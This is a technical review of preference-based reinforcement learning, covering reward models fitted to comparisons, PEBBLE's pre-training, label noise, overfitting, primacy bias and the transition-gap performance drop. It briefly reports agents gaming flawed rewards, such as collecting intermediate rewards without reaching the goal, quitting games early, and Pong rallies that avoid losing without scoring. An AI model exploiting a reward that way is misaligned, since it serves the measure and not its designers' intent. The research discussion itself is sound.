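# Warm-starting the reward model before online preference-based reinforcement learning, and the performance drop at the transition

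## How preference-based reinforcement learning runs, from pre-training to online feedback

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on a reward learned from comparisons between pieces of its behaviour, rather than a reward written by an engineer. Many systems begin with a pre-training phase, in which the agent explores without receiving any comparisons. When that phase ends, the agent starts learning from a reward model (the neural network that predicts the reward) fitted to the first few comparisons, and the agent's performance on the real task can fall.

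Learning a reward from comparisons is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to specify it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone could write a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings, but an agent that maximises such a formula will often do something nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects such cases, including agents that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. The survey also traces the better-known term RLHF back to preference-based reinforcement learning. The two names overlap in use, though RLHF now covers other kinds of feedback, such as corrections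 and comments in natural language.

### Policy, return, critic and replay buffer

In Walker Walk, a standard task, a simulated two-legged robot has to learn to walk. At every time step, the agent receives a state, which is 24 numbers describing the robot's body, and chooses an action, which is six numbers that drive its joints. The policy is the network that turns states into actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns a reward after each action. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward on Walker Walk as a number between 0 and 1 per step, over episodes of 1,000 steps, so a perfect episode scores 1,000.

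The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

With the usual discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Most systems in this field learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a second network beside the policy. This network, the critic, estimates the return that follows a given action in a given state, and its output goes by the letter $Q$. Training shrinks the squared gap between the critic's estimate now and the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

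$$\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)^2$$

Here $V(s_{t+1})$ is the value of the next state, computed from a slowly updated copy of the critic, with a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with high critic values. The reward therefore affects the policy only through the critic, so a critic trained on bad rewards will make a good policy worse.

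SAC also keeps a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and repeatedly draws random batches from it for training. Reusing transitions lets the agent learn from less experience, but it also means the agent keeps learning from rewards recorded long ago, which is a problem when the reward keeps changing.

### The training loop

In preference-based reinforcement learning the environment supplies no reward, and the following loop takes its place.

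1. The agent acts under its current policy. The reward model computes a reward for each step, and the transition goes into the replay buffer.
2. At a query session, the program picks pairs of segments from the stored behaviour. A segment is a short stretch of states and actions, often 50 steps. A teacher marks the better one of each pair, calls the two equal, or declares them incomparable, in which case the program discards the pair.
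3. The reward model trains on all the labels so far.
4. The program recomputes every reward in the replay buffer with the new reward model. This is relabelling.
5. The agent resumes, and updates its critic and policy from the relabelled buffer until the next query session.

Christiano and colleagues established this loop with deep networks, though without the fourth step. They used algorithms that learn mainly from fresh experience, because these work better when the reward keeps changing. Contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer on average, for a total of between half an hour and five hours per experiment. Their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

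A system could also fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Kaufmann and colleagues point out three practical advantages of fitting a reward model first and then training the policy on it: fitting the reward model is an ordinary supervised learning problem, researchers can test the reward model on its own, and the agent can practise on the large amount of behaviour that nobody labelled. On that unlabelled behaviour, however, the agent depends on the reward model's extrapolation.

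### From comparisons to a reward

The teacher only ever compares, yet the agent needs a number at every step. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the predicted reward and $\sigma^1, \sigma^2$ for the two segments. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

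Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y) \in \mathcal D} \Big( y(1)\,\ln P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + y(2)\,\ln P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

The label $y$ is $(1,0)$ if the teacher prefers the first segment, $(0,1)$ for the second and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie.

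Suppose the reward model predicts a mean reward of 0.30 per step on one 50-step segment and 0.26 on another. The sums are 15 and 13, a difference of 2, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. A gap of only 0.04 per step produces a fairly confident prediction because it adds up over 50 steps. If the teacher chooses the first segment, the loss on this pair is 0.13 and training barely changes the model. If the teacher chooses the second, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient with respect to the difference between the two sums is about seven times as large. A wrong label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore has a large effect.

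The label also applies only to the sum over all 50 steps, so it doesn't show which steps made one segment better. The reward model can divide the credit among them in any way that gets the total right.

Adding the same constant to every predicted reward does not change these comparisons. Both 50-step sums rise by 50 times the constant, so their difference stays at 2 and the probability stays at 88%. This requires segments of equal length, which researchers generally use, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of the reward. But the critic estimates sums of rewards, which do depend on that level. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.1 to every reward raises the discounted sum over an unending run by 10. Two reward models that agree on every comparison can therefore require quite different critics. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by normalising the predicted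 rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

### PEBBLE, step by step

Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced PEBBLE in 2021. It extends the 2017 loop with relabelling, which lets the agent learn with SAC, and a pre-training phase without a teacher. It is still the common starting point for work on this problem. *SURF* used it as a backbone in 2022, and *PRIMT* (2025) uses PEBBLE as the base for every method it compares.

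Without pre-training, the policy acts more or less at random in the first query session. A walker, for example, twitches on the ground, and most of its clips look alike. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the same group, points out that random behaviour covers few states and isn't coherent enough for a teacher to convey much by preferring one clip to another. As a result, the system uses many queries before the agent makes visible progress. Earlier work avoided this problem by using demonstrations of the task, but good demonstrations are often too expensive to obtain.

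PEBBLE instead gives the agent an exploration reward, which needs no human labels:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among the states in the comparison set. If that neighbour is at distance 1, the reward is 0. At distance 0.1 it is about −2.3, and every doubling of the distance adds 0.69. The reward is low in crowded regions and high far from familiar states, so an agent that maximises it visits a wide range of states. The reward contains no information about the task, so a walker that falls over in many different ways could score better than one that walks steadily. The reward for a given posture also falls during the phase, since a posture that was new early on has close neighbours later.

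The phase is short. *SURF* (2022) lists 10,000 steps of pre-training among PEBBLE's settings, and the B-Pref experiments use the same number. On Walker Walk that is ten episodes. At the end of it the parts of the system are in different conditions:

- The policy carries over. It has learned to produce varied behaviour.
- The stored transitions carry over too. They supply the segments for the first query session, and relabelling replaces their exploration rewards with predictions from the reward model.
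- PEBBLE resets the critic, as Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, state explicitly. The critic's estimates referred to the exploration reward, and the agent no longer pursues that.
- The reward model still has its random initial parameters, because pre-training never touched it.

The first query session then fits the reward model to its first batch of labels, and the online phase begins. In the B-Pref experiments with a total budget of 1,000 labels on Walker Walk, sessions take place every 20,000 steps and collect 100 labels each. The reward model fitted to the first 100 labels therefore supplies the agent's rewards for twice as long as pre-training lasted. The model is also fairly large, averaging three networks that each have three layers of 256 units. With the 30 inputs of Walker Walk (24 for the state, six for the action), each network has about 140,000 parameters.

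Using three networks also helps the program choose queries. After the networks are trained on the same labels, their predictions still differ on some pairs of segments, and the program can send those pairs to the teacher first. On Quadruped Walk, a task with a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that choosing queries by uncertainty gave better results than choosing them at random, but Christiano and colleagues had found that it gave worse results in some of their tasks. The size of the first batch may not matter much. When Lee and colleagues halved or doubled it while keeping the total number of labels fixed, they saw no large gain in most environments, although they tested this only with a teacher who never errs.

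Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested pre-training in PEBBLE and reported that unsupervised exploration substantially increases how much the agent learns from each query. This supports the argument about poor early clips. The later benchmark by Lee and colleagues adds little evidence because it gave every method the same pre-training, including the runs on the true reward. Even if the agent learns more per query, its performance can still drop when it switches from pre-training to online feedback. Cheng and colleagues observed such a drop, which they call the transition gap, and proposed training the reward model during pre-training so that it no longer starts from random parameters.

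### The usual test bed

Nearly all the experiments use simulated robots from two collections. The DeepMind Control Suite supplies locomotion tasks, such as Walker Walk, Quadruped Walk and Cheetah Run. Meta-World supplies robot-arm tasks, such as Button Press, Sweep Into (push an object into a hole) and Hammer. Researchers usually report the true episode return for the first collection and the percentage of successful attempts for the second. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues picked two tasks from each collection. To avoid the added difficulties of camera images and sparse rewards, they gave the agent its state as exact numbers and used true rewards that give some signal at every step.

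The agent never has access to the true reward, but the experimenters do. They use it to score the finished agent, to train a reference agent with SAC whose result serves as the upper bound, and to run the scripted teacher, a program that answers the comparisons in place of a person. B-Pref defines six such teachers, each of which differs from the perfect teacher in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
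|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the segment with the higher true return, always |
| Stoc | Draws its answer at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the true reward |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but flips the label in 10% of cases |
| Skip | Refuses the pair if neither segment earns enough |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

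For the Myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight. The thresholds for Skip and Equal grow with the agent's performance. For example, once a walker averages 500 points per episode, the Equal teacher calls a tie whenever the true returns of two segments differ by less than 2.5 points, so it would label segments with returns of 15 and 13 as equal. The Stoc teacher would prefer the worse segment of that pair 12% of the time.

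The most common choice is a teacher that ranks segments strictly by true return, sometimes with added errors. *PB²* (2025) explains that the Bradley-Terry formula is then used only to fit the reward model, not to produce the labels. The fitting therefore assumes that the teacher's choices are partly random, although without added errors they are perfectly consistent. Once the reward model ranks every labelled pair correctly, increasing the differences between its predicted rewards lowers the loss further. The output layer limits this by keeping each predicted reward between −1 and 1.

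The basic algorithm does well on the easier tasks when the labels are correct. Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE with the Oracle teacher and got an average return of 877 on Walker Walk and 620 on Quadruped Walk. It succeeded in every attempt at Button Press but in only 37% of attempts at Hammer. Lee and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true one along the path of a fully trained agent, and the two curves follow each other reasonably well. This comparison doesn't show how accurate the learned reward is at the beginning of training, when the trouble with early labels occurs.

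Wrong labels do much more damage. In B-Pref, both tested algorithms often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. When Cheng and colleagues raised the share of flipped labels to 30%, PEBBLE's return on Walker Walk was 431. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar drop on Hammer, from a return of 2,478 with 10% of labels flipped at random to 437 with 30%.

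The results also vary widely from run to run. In the same study, PEBBLE's return on Sweep Into with 10% errors was 850, with a standard deviation of 934. A difference between two methods on a task like that means little unless it is very large or based on many runs. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports the mean of the middle half of the runs, as B-Pref did, to limit the effect of a few extreme runs.

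*STAIR* (2025), like most work in this line, treats SAC trained on the true reward as an upper bound, an assumption that deserves some caution. Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on human comparisons beat agents trained on the true reward in some tasks. They suggest that people may reward useful intermediate steps that the true reward leaves out. A scripted teacher that bases its preferences only on the true reward cannot add this information.

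A larger doubt is how well a program can replace a human teacher. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested the same algorithms with scripted and human labels. One algorithm did markedly worse with the scripted labels, and the paper concludes that the two kinds are not interchangeable. Human labels can also be far noisier than the benchmark assumes. B-Pref's Mistake teacher errs in 10% of cases, but when Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips, nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward.

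## Why a reward model fitted only to early comparisons misleads later learning

A reward model can mislead the agent even if the teacher labels every comparison correctly. The first comparisons cover only early behaviour, and the reward model learns whatever separates the preferred clips from the rejected ones. The policy then changes to increase predicted reward, and the agent reaches states that appear in none of the labelled clips. The reward model still predicts rewards for those states, and the critic learns from them as it would from predictions supported by labelled data. Training therefore steers the policy towards states whose predicted reward is too high.

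In a simplified walker example, the true reward per step is half the torso height plus half the forward speed. In the early clips, two segments typically differ by 0.1 in height but by only 0.01 in speed. Over 50 steps, height then contributes 2.5 to the difference between the two sums, and speed contributes 0.25. A second reward model is identical to the correct one except that the sign of its speed term is reversed, which penalises moving forwards. If the taller segment is also the faster one, the correct model gives a 94% probability that the teacher prefers it, and the reversed model gives 90%. A small batch of labels is hardly enough to distinguish the two. But once the agent can move at a speed of 1, the speed term adds 25 to a segment's sum in the correct model and subtracts 25 in the reversed one.

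The errors also do more harm than their average size suggests. Even if the reward model's predictions for unfamiliar states are too low as often as they are too high, training moves the policy towards the highest predictions, so the agent ends up mostly in states the model overrates. In the ordinary loop, the next query session can correct this, because the teacher sees clips of the new behaviour and ranks them lower.

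### Learning without later comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested learning without that correction in a variant they call "no online queries", where they collected all the labels at the start of training. On simulated robots, they used 700 labels from a scripted teacher and averaged five runs per task. On Atari games, they used about 5,000 labels and three runs per game.

The full algorithm also begins with labels from an untrained policy, but it collects most of its labels later. On the robot tasks, the first batch is 175 labels, a quarter of the total. The labeling rate then falls gradually, reaching half its initial value after 2 million steps. On Atari, the first batch is 500 of 5,500 labels.

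The variant with only early labels performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the states an agent visits change during training, so the early labels capture only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises this part can behave bizarrely. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. A model fitted to such clips could learn to penalise missing the ball without learning to reward beating the opponent.

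The paper shows learning curves for each task, but its discussion describes only Pong and doesn't name any task on which early labels did little harm. The poor overall result therefore doesn't establish that the damage was equal on every task.

The design helps identify the cause. On the robots, both versions had 700 labels, so the number of labels can't explain the difference in results. The restricted version received no later labels, so a failure to learn from them can't explain it either. The main difference between the versions was the range of behaviour their labels covered.

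In normal training, missing coverage can occur alongside two other problems. The model can overfit to a small number of labels, and its early training can continue to affect it after better labels arrive. The three problems have different remedies. Fixing missing coverage requires labels on new behaviour. Overfitting can improve with more labels on the same behaviour, or with a loss that discourages overconfidence. If early training is still affecting the model, a fresh network trained on the same labels should do better than the old one.

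### Missing coverage

A reward model's training data can include too little bad behaviour as well as too little good behaviour. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models alongside an agent on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They then froze each reward model, trained new agents on it from random parameters, and scored those agents by the true reward.

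One experiment varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million total steps, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. Each setting had ten reward-learning runs, and five new agents trained on each resulting reward model. Longer training improved the original agent, but the new agents did worse.

The mix of labelled clips may explain this. In an example run with 8 million steps, most clips showed behaviour with a high true reward, while in one with 1 million steps they were spread more evenly from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues propose that the reward model from the longer run had overfitted to good running and gave little useful guidance to an agent still learning to run. The original agent didn't have this problem because it had trained with an earlier version of the reward model while it was still clumsy.

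Good performance by the original agent is therefore weak evidence that the reward model describes the task. The RLHF survey by Kaufmann and colleagues cites this finding in its discussion of online improvements. McKinney and colleagues also point to a short 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that found similar failures on Atari, but caution that those failures may have a different cause.

One example is a small gridworld with an inside room and an outside room joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the labels gave little information about the outside room, and the neural networks predicted falsely high rewards in some of its cells. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged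 five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The networks made different errors in the outside room, so averaging them lowered those falsely high predictions.

PEBBLE averages three networks, so it may already have some of this protection. The HalfCheetah experiments used only one, so they don't show how much an ensemble would have helped. In a simpler gridworld, training the original agent for longer did not noticeably harm the new agents.

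Other learned rewards have also worked when reused to train new policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses preferences to correct an imperfect reward function. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in all three environments tested, which simulate traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose environment, however, the new policy deteriorated when it trained for many more steps than the original policy had. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps that the repair used.

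The problem also arises without comparisons. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), the reward models had access to the true reward at every step of an expert's behaviour. One of them matched the true reward closely on those steps, yet gave very different values in a changed environment. An inaccurate reward harms the agent only if it changes which behaviour scores best. In one case the distorted reward still led to a good policy, while in another it would have drawn the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving a true return of zero.

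Even unlimited labels of the same behaviour might not fix this. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a reward model depends on its training distribution even with infinite data, because it scores each response relative to the others in the data. This dependence matters most when no single score can reproduce all the teacher's preferences. The argument comes from work on language models. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also on language models, reports that reward models predicted only about 50–60% of the preferences in later batches.

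### Overfitting to few labels

A reward model trained on very few labels can also score familiar behaviour incorrectly. A two-way choice conveys at most one bit, so 100 comparisons provide at most 100 bits for fitting about 140,000 parameters per network. Many different settings of those parameters will reproduce all 100 answers.

The usual loss makes this worse because it keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, where $\Delta$ is the total predicted reward of the preferred segment minus that of the rejected one. Even with the limits on the output layer, $\Delta$ can reach 100 for two 50-step segments.

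Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, replace the hard label $(1,0)$ with a softer one, $(1-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$. The loss becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}-\varepsilon\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

and its minimum is now at a finite difference:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With their setting of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2.94, or about 0.06 per step, and rises if the difference grows further. Christiano and colleagues had limited confidence differently, by assuming that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 95% and limits the penalty for a contradictory label, but the loss still falls as the difference grows.

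STAR builds on PEBBLE, and its second change addresses overestimation by the critic. The critic's training target includes the estimated value of the next action, which the policy chose because that estimate was high. If the estimate is too high, the error passes into the new estimate. STAR therefore trains an additional, more conservative critic using only actions in the replay buffer, and penalises the policy for deviating from the actions to which this critic assigns high values.

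To check the reward model's accuracy, Bai and colleagues plotted learned and true rewards over time on Cheetah Run and on Window Open, a robot-arm task. The learned reward followed the true one more closely, and fluctuated less, with soft labels than without them. The paper gives no numerical measure of accuracy, and the comparison uses behaviour from a policy trained with STAR, so it is weak evidence of how the reward model performs on behaviour that no policy has yet produced.

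Their figures for final performance are more informative. They removed each of the two changes in turn, and then both:

| Task | Labels | Full STAR | No soft labels | No policy penalty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (return) | 100 | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open (success) | 100 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 4,000 | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

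Soft labels helped on all three tasks. The best $\varepsilon$ tended to be larger on tasks with fewer labels, as expected if soft labels reduce overfitting. Sweep Into fits this explanation less well, since removing soft labels there lowered performance by 21.5 percentage points despite 4,000 labels. Either overfitting persists with that many labels or soft labels help for some other reason. Removing the policy penalty lowered performance more than removing soft labels on every task, so a better-fitted reward model solves only part of the problem.

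Bai and colleagues also measured the critic's errors on Cheetah Run by comparing its average value estimate over 10,000 states with the true discounted return of the current policy. SURF overestimated the return by 32%, MRN (another method built on PEBBLE) by 25%, and STAR by 7%. However, the critic learned from predicted rewards, and comparisons between segments do not fix the level of those rewards. Some of the gap could therefore come from a difference in level or scale between the predicted and true rewards, rather than from harmful overestimation by the critic.

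### Early training that persists after new labels arrive

STAR and PEBBLE both initialize the reward model randomly once, then continue training it from the previous session's parameters in each query session. This saves computation, but a network that starts from an earlier solution may end up worse than one trained from scratch on the same data.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, demonstrated this with image classifiers. They trained a network on half of a dataset, continued training it on the whole, and compared it with a fresh network trained only on the whole. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fresh network usually did better on new images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an 18-layer network reached 78.0% accuracy from a fresh start and 74.4% from a warm one. A three-layer network, which is closer to the reward models discussed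 here, reached 39.4% from a fresh start and 36.1% from a warm one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the three-layer network's accuracies were 76.7% and 69.4%, respectively.

Since the two halves were random samples of the same dataset, missing coverage can't explain the difference. A few passes over the first half were enough to cause lasting damage. In another experiment, Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time, much as query sessions add labels, and the gap widened as the data grew. The gap was also larger when the first round contained a smaller share of the data, which is a concern for reward models that start with a small first batch.

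They found a simple remedy, which they call "shrink and perturb". Before each new round, every parameter $\theta$ moves towards zero and receives a little random noise $p$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\lambda\theta_{\text{old}}+p,\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, the network matched the accuracy of freshly initialized networks and trained much faster. In a warm-started network, new examples produce far larger gradients than examples it has already fitted. Shrinking the parameters makes the network less confident about the old examples, so old and new examples contribute more equally to training.

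However, Ash and Adams found that warm starts often help when the second round has little data, and do harm mainly when it has plenty. Preference-based reinforcement learning usually has only hundreds or a few thousand labels, so a warm start may help there.

Early overfitting can do more harm in reinforcement learning because the agent collects its own data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define "primacy bias" as an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages later learning. They updated a SAC agent 100,000 times on its first 100 data points from Quadruped Run, then let training continue normally. The agent never recovered, even after collecting nearly a million more transitions.

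In a second test, Nikishin and colleagues showed that an agent can collect useful experience yet lose the ability to learn from it. They updated an agent nine times per step, and it performed poorly. When they gave its replay buffer to an agent with fresh parameters, the new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance.

Periodically resetting the networks while keeping the replay buffer repaired much of the damage. On DeepMind Control Suite tasks, resets raised SAC's average return, measured over the middle half of the runs, from 501 to 656. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and they made no major difference on Cheetah Run.

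These experiments concern the policy and the critic, and PEBBLE already removes some effects of early training by resetting the critic at the end of pre-training. A brief search of the literature found no experiment that directly tests whether a preference-based reward model suffers from primacy bias. Such a test would train one reward model continuously and another from scratch on the same accumulated labels, then compare their accuracy on recent behaviour and the performance of the agents trained with them.

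The closest parallel is in agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what happens after each action. In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) found that resetting the agent's own parameters reduced its performance, while resetting the world model improved it. The bias can therefore be in the part of the system that supplies the training signal, which in preference-based reinforcement learning is the reward model. *Residual Reward Models* also reports that a reward model trained first on demonstrations almost stopped changing when preference training began, but the loss function changed at the same time, so the early data may not be the only cause.

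To limit the influence of old data on Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. This gives recent behaviour more weight, but it does not remove any effect the earlier labels have already had on the network's parameters. They do not report a separate test of this restriction.

### When an early batch is enough

Early labels can be enough if both the reward and the reward model are simple. Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards in their robot tasks were all quadratic functions of the state features, so they could have used a much simpler reward model. For the 30 inputs of Walker Walk, a quadratic function without a constant has 495 coefficients, a tiny fraction of the number of parameters in each of PEBBLE's networks, so it can make errors in far fewer ways outside its training data.

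A reward model fitted to early comparisons can mislead later learning even when the true reward is simple. The reward on HalfCheetah is close to linear, yet the neural network reward models of McKinney and colleagues still failed to train new agents. Even a linear model needs early clips in which every important feature varies. The simplified walker above had a linear reward with only two terms, but its early labels contained almost no information about speed.

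Broad coverage helps with this, and exploration before the first query session can provide it. On HalfCheetah, the more evenly spread clips were associated with better results for new agents. But the early clips have to include the differences that matter later. PEBBLE's usual pre-training lasts only ten episodes on Walker Walk. That is enough to produce a variety of falls and postures, but unlikely to produce both a slow and a fast steady walk for the teacher to compare.

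A fixed batch can also be enough if the agent stays close to the behaviour in it. Bai and colleagues tested this with existing datasets of robot behaviour and a fixed set of 100 to 1,000 human comparisons per task. Their method discourages the policy from actions that the dataset does not support. On four locomotion datasets it averaged 91.5 points, while two algorithms that used the true reward averaged 84.4 and 90.3. On maze navigation it averaged 58.7, and the better of those two algorithms averaged 58.8.

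A fixed batch did not guarantee these results, since a standard reward model fitted to the same human labels averaged only 62.4 on locomotion and 20.2 in the mazes. The datasets also contained much competent behaviour, including expert demonstrations in two of the four locomotion sets, so a policy could stay close to them and still do well. But a walker's first clips show it on the ground, and a policy that had to stay close to them would keep it there.

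## What causes the drop when online feedback begins

At the first query session, a reward model fitted only to early comparisons replaces the exploration reward, and the agent's true return can fall before it rises.

Cheng and colleagues documented this transition gap in their paper on RIME, a method for learning from partly wrong labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, the return on both Walker Walk and Quadruped Walk fell after pre-training ended. They call the gap dramatic and argue that earlier preference-based work had neglected it.

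The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. The plot covers only two tasks at a single error rate, and the text doesn't state how large the drop is or how long recovery takes. All the plotted runs include some wrong labels, so they don't show how much of the drop would remain with a teacher who never errs. The length of pre-training is also uncertain. The caption gives 20,000 steps (20 episodes), but the hyperparameter tables give 9,000 (nine episodes) for these tasks. The difference could matter because an agent that has explored for longer may have more to lose.

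When 30% of the labels are wrong, the first batch contains very little information. Each yes-or-no label conveys at most 0.12 bits, so the 100 labels in the first batch on Walker Walk convey at most about 12 bits, and the 400 on Quadruped Walk at most about 47. The reward model has to use this little information to assign a reward to every stored state and action.

### From the first labels to a worse policy

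In the explanation that Cheng and colleagues give, the damage reaches the policy through the critic. The critic learns from a biased reward model, gives the policy a poor learning signal, and so erases what the policy gained during pre-training. Step by step, this happens as follows in PEBBLE:

1. Pre-training ends, and the program replaces the critic with one that has random parameters.
2. The reward model fits the first batch of labels, including the wrong ones.
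3. The program relabels the whole replay buffer with this reward model.
4. The critic trains on the new rewards, starting from values that have nothing to do with the task.
5. The policy shifts towards the actions with the highest values, and loses some of the behaviour it had learned.

Keeping the old critic might not prevent the drop, because the policy would keep favoring novelty until the critic adjusted to the new reward.

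Relabelling the buffer makes the change abrupt. If the buffer holds 9,000 transitions, all 9,000 rewards change between one critic update and the next, so any error in the new reward model immediately affects every transition the critic learns from.

The change in the critic's values can be much larger than the change in the rewards. Suppose the mean stored reward is 0 before the first query session and 0.5 after it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value that the critic has to learn moves from 0 to

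$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.99}=50$$

The reward's overall level can shift even if the reward model ranks every segment correctly, because comparisons do not determine that level.

The critic also takes a long time to approach 50. The first training targets rise by only 0.5, because the rest of each target comes from the critic's slowly updated copy. In the settings Cheng and colleagues list, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at every second update. Even if the critic fitted each target perfectly, it would take about 40,000 updates to get 63% of the way to 50. With one update per environment step, its value would reach only about 20 before the next query session, 20,000 steps later, changed the rewards again.

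The policy depends only on the differences in value between actions, so a rise in the values does harm only if it is uneven. A neural network is unlikely to raise them all equally. Suppose one action earns 0.1 more reward than another on each of the next five steps, so its value is about 0.5 higher. A 2% error in a value of 50 is 1.0, which is enough to reverse the order of the two actions. The policy then learns to prefer the worse one.

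This account gives two possible causes for the drop, a critic without useful values and an inaccurate reward model, and the plot does not separate them. In the comparison run, Cheng and colleagues trained the reward model during pre-training, which also let them keep the critic. The drop was smaller and the recovery faster, but either change could be responsible. Separating the two causes would require four versions of the same run, covering each combination of a reset or kept critic with an accurate or flawed reward model.

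### How far a reward error can move the critic

Cheng and colleagues support their account with a bound on the harm that a flawed reward model can do to value estimates. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\delta$ an upper limit on the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the policy $\pi$ encounters:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^\pi}\,\big|\hat r(s,a)-r^*(s,a)\big|\le\delta$$

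Here $\rho^\pi$ is the distribution of those states and actions. The values of the same policy under the two rewards then differ on average by at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^\pi}\,\big|Q^\pi_{\hat r}(s,a)-Q^\pi_{r^*}(s,a)\big|\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof sums the error over time. The current step contributes at most $\delta$, the next at most $\gamma\delta$, and the one after that at most $\gamma^2\delta$, so the total is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.05 can therefore produce an average value error of up to 5. If rewards are between 0 and 1, values are between 0 and 100, so an error of 5 is 5% of the full range.

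A large value error can be harmless, however. If the reward model adds 0.05 to the true reward everywhere, every value is too high by exactly 5 and the error reaches the bound. But if episodes cannot end early, the best policy stays the same. The error affects the policy only if it changes how the actions rank, and the bound limits only the size of the error.

It also depends on the agent's current policy. Suppose the reward model is correct except for one crouching posture, which it overrates by 1, and the current policy crouches in 1% of its steps. The average reward error is 0.01 and the bound is 1. Training then makes the agent crouch more often, because the predicted reward for crouching is so high. Once the agent crouches all the time, the average error is 1 and the bound is 100. A small error just before the switch therefore doesn't guarantee a small error just after it. Accuracy on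 the labelled clips is even less of a guarantee, because the bound depends on the error in the states the policy visits, labelled or not.

Finally, both values in the bound are exact values under their respective rewards. The critic is a network that only approximates such a value, and its approximation is very poor right after a reset. Even with a perfect reward model, when $\delta$ and the bound are both 0, the random critic can still ruin the policy.

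### The same drop when the reward is known

Experiments in ordinary reinforcement learning show that a poor critic can badly hurt performance even when the reward is correct, so wrong labels are evidently not necessary for a drop. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to a medium level of performance, gave it a random critic, and continued training. Performance decayed, and the agent lost the good policy it had started with. This is the closest parallel to PEBBLE's critic reset, and Cheng and colleagues cite it as such.

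Uchendu and colleagues also repeated the test after first training the critic on data from 100,000 steps of the pre-trained policy acting, before fine-tuning began. They regard this as a stronger baseline for their own method. However, 100,000 steps is a lot by the standards of preference-based learning, about ten times the length of PEBBLE's whole pre-training phase.

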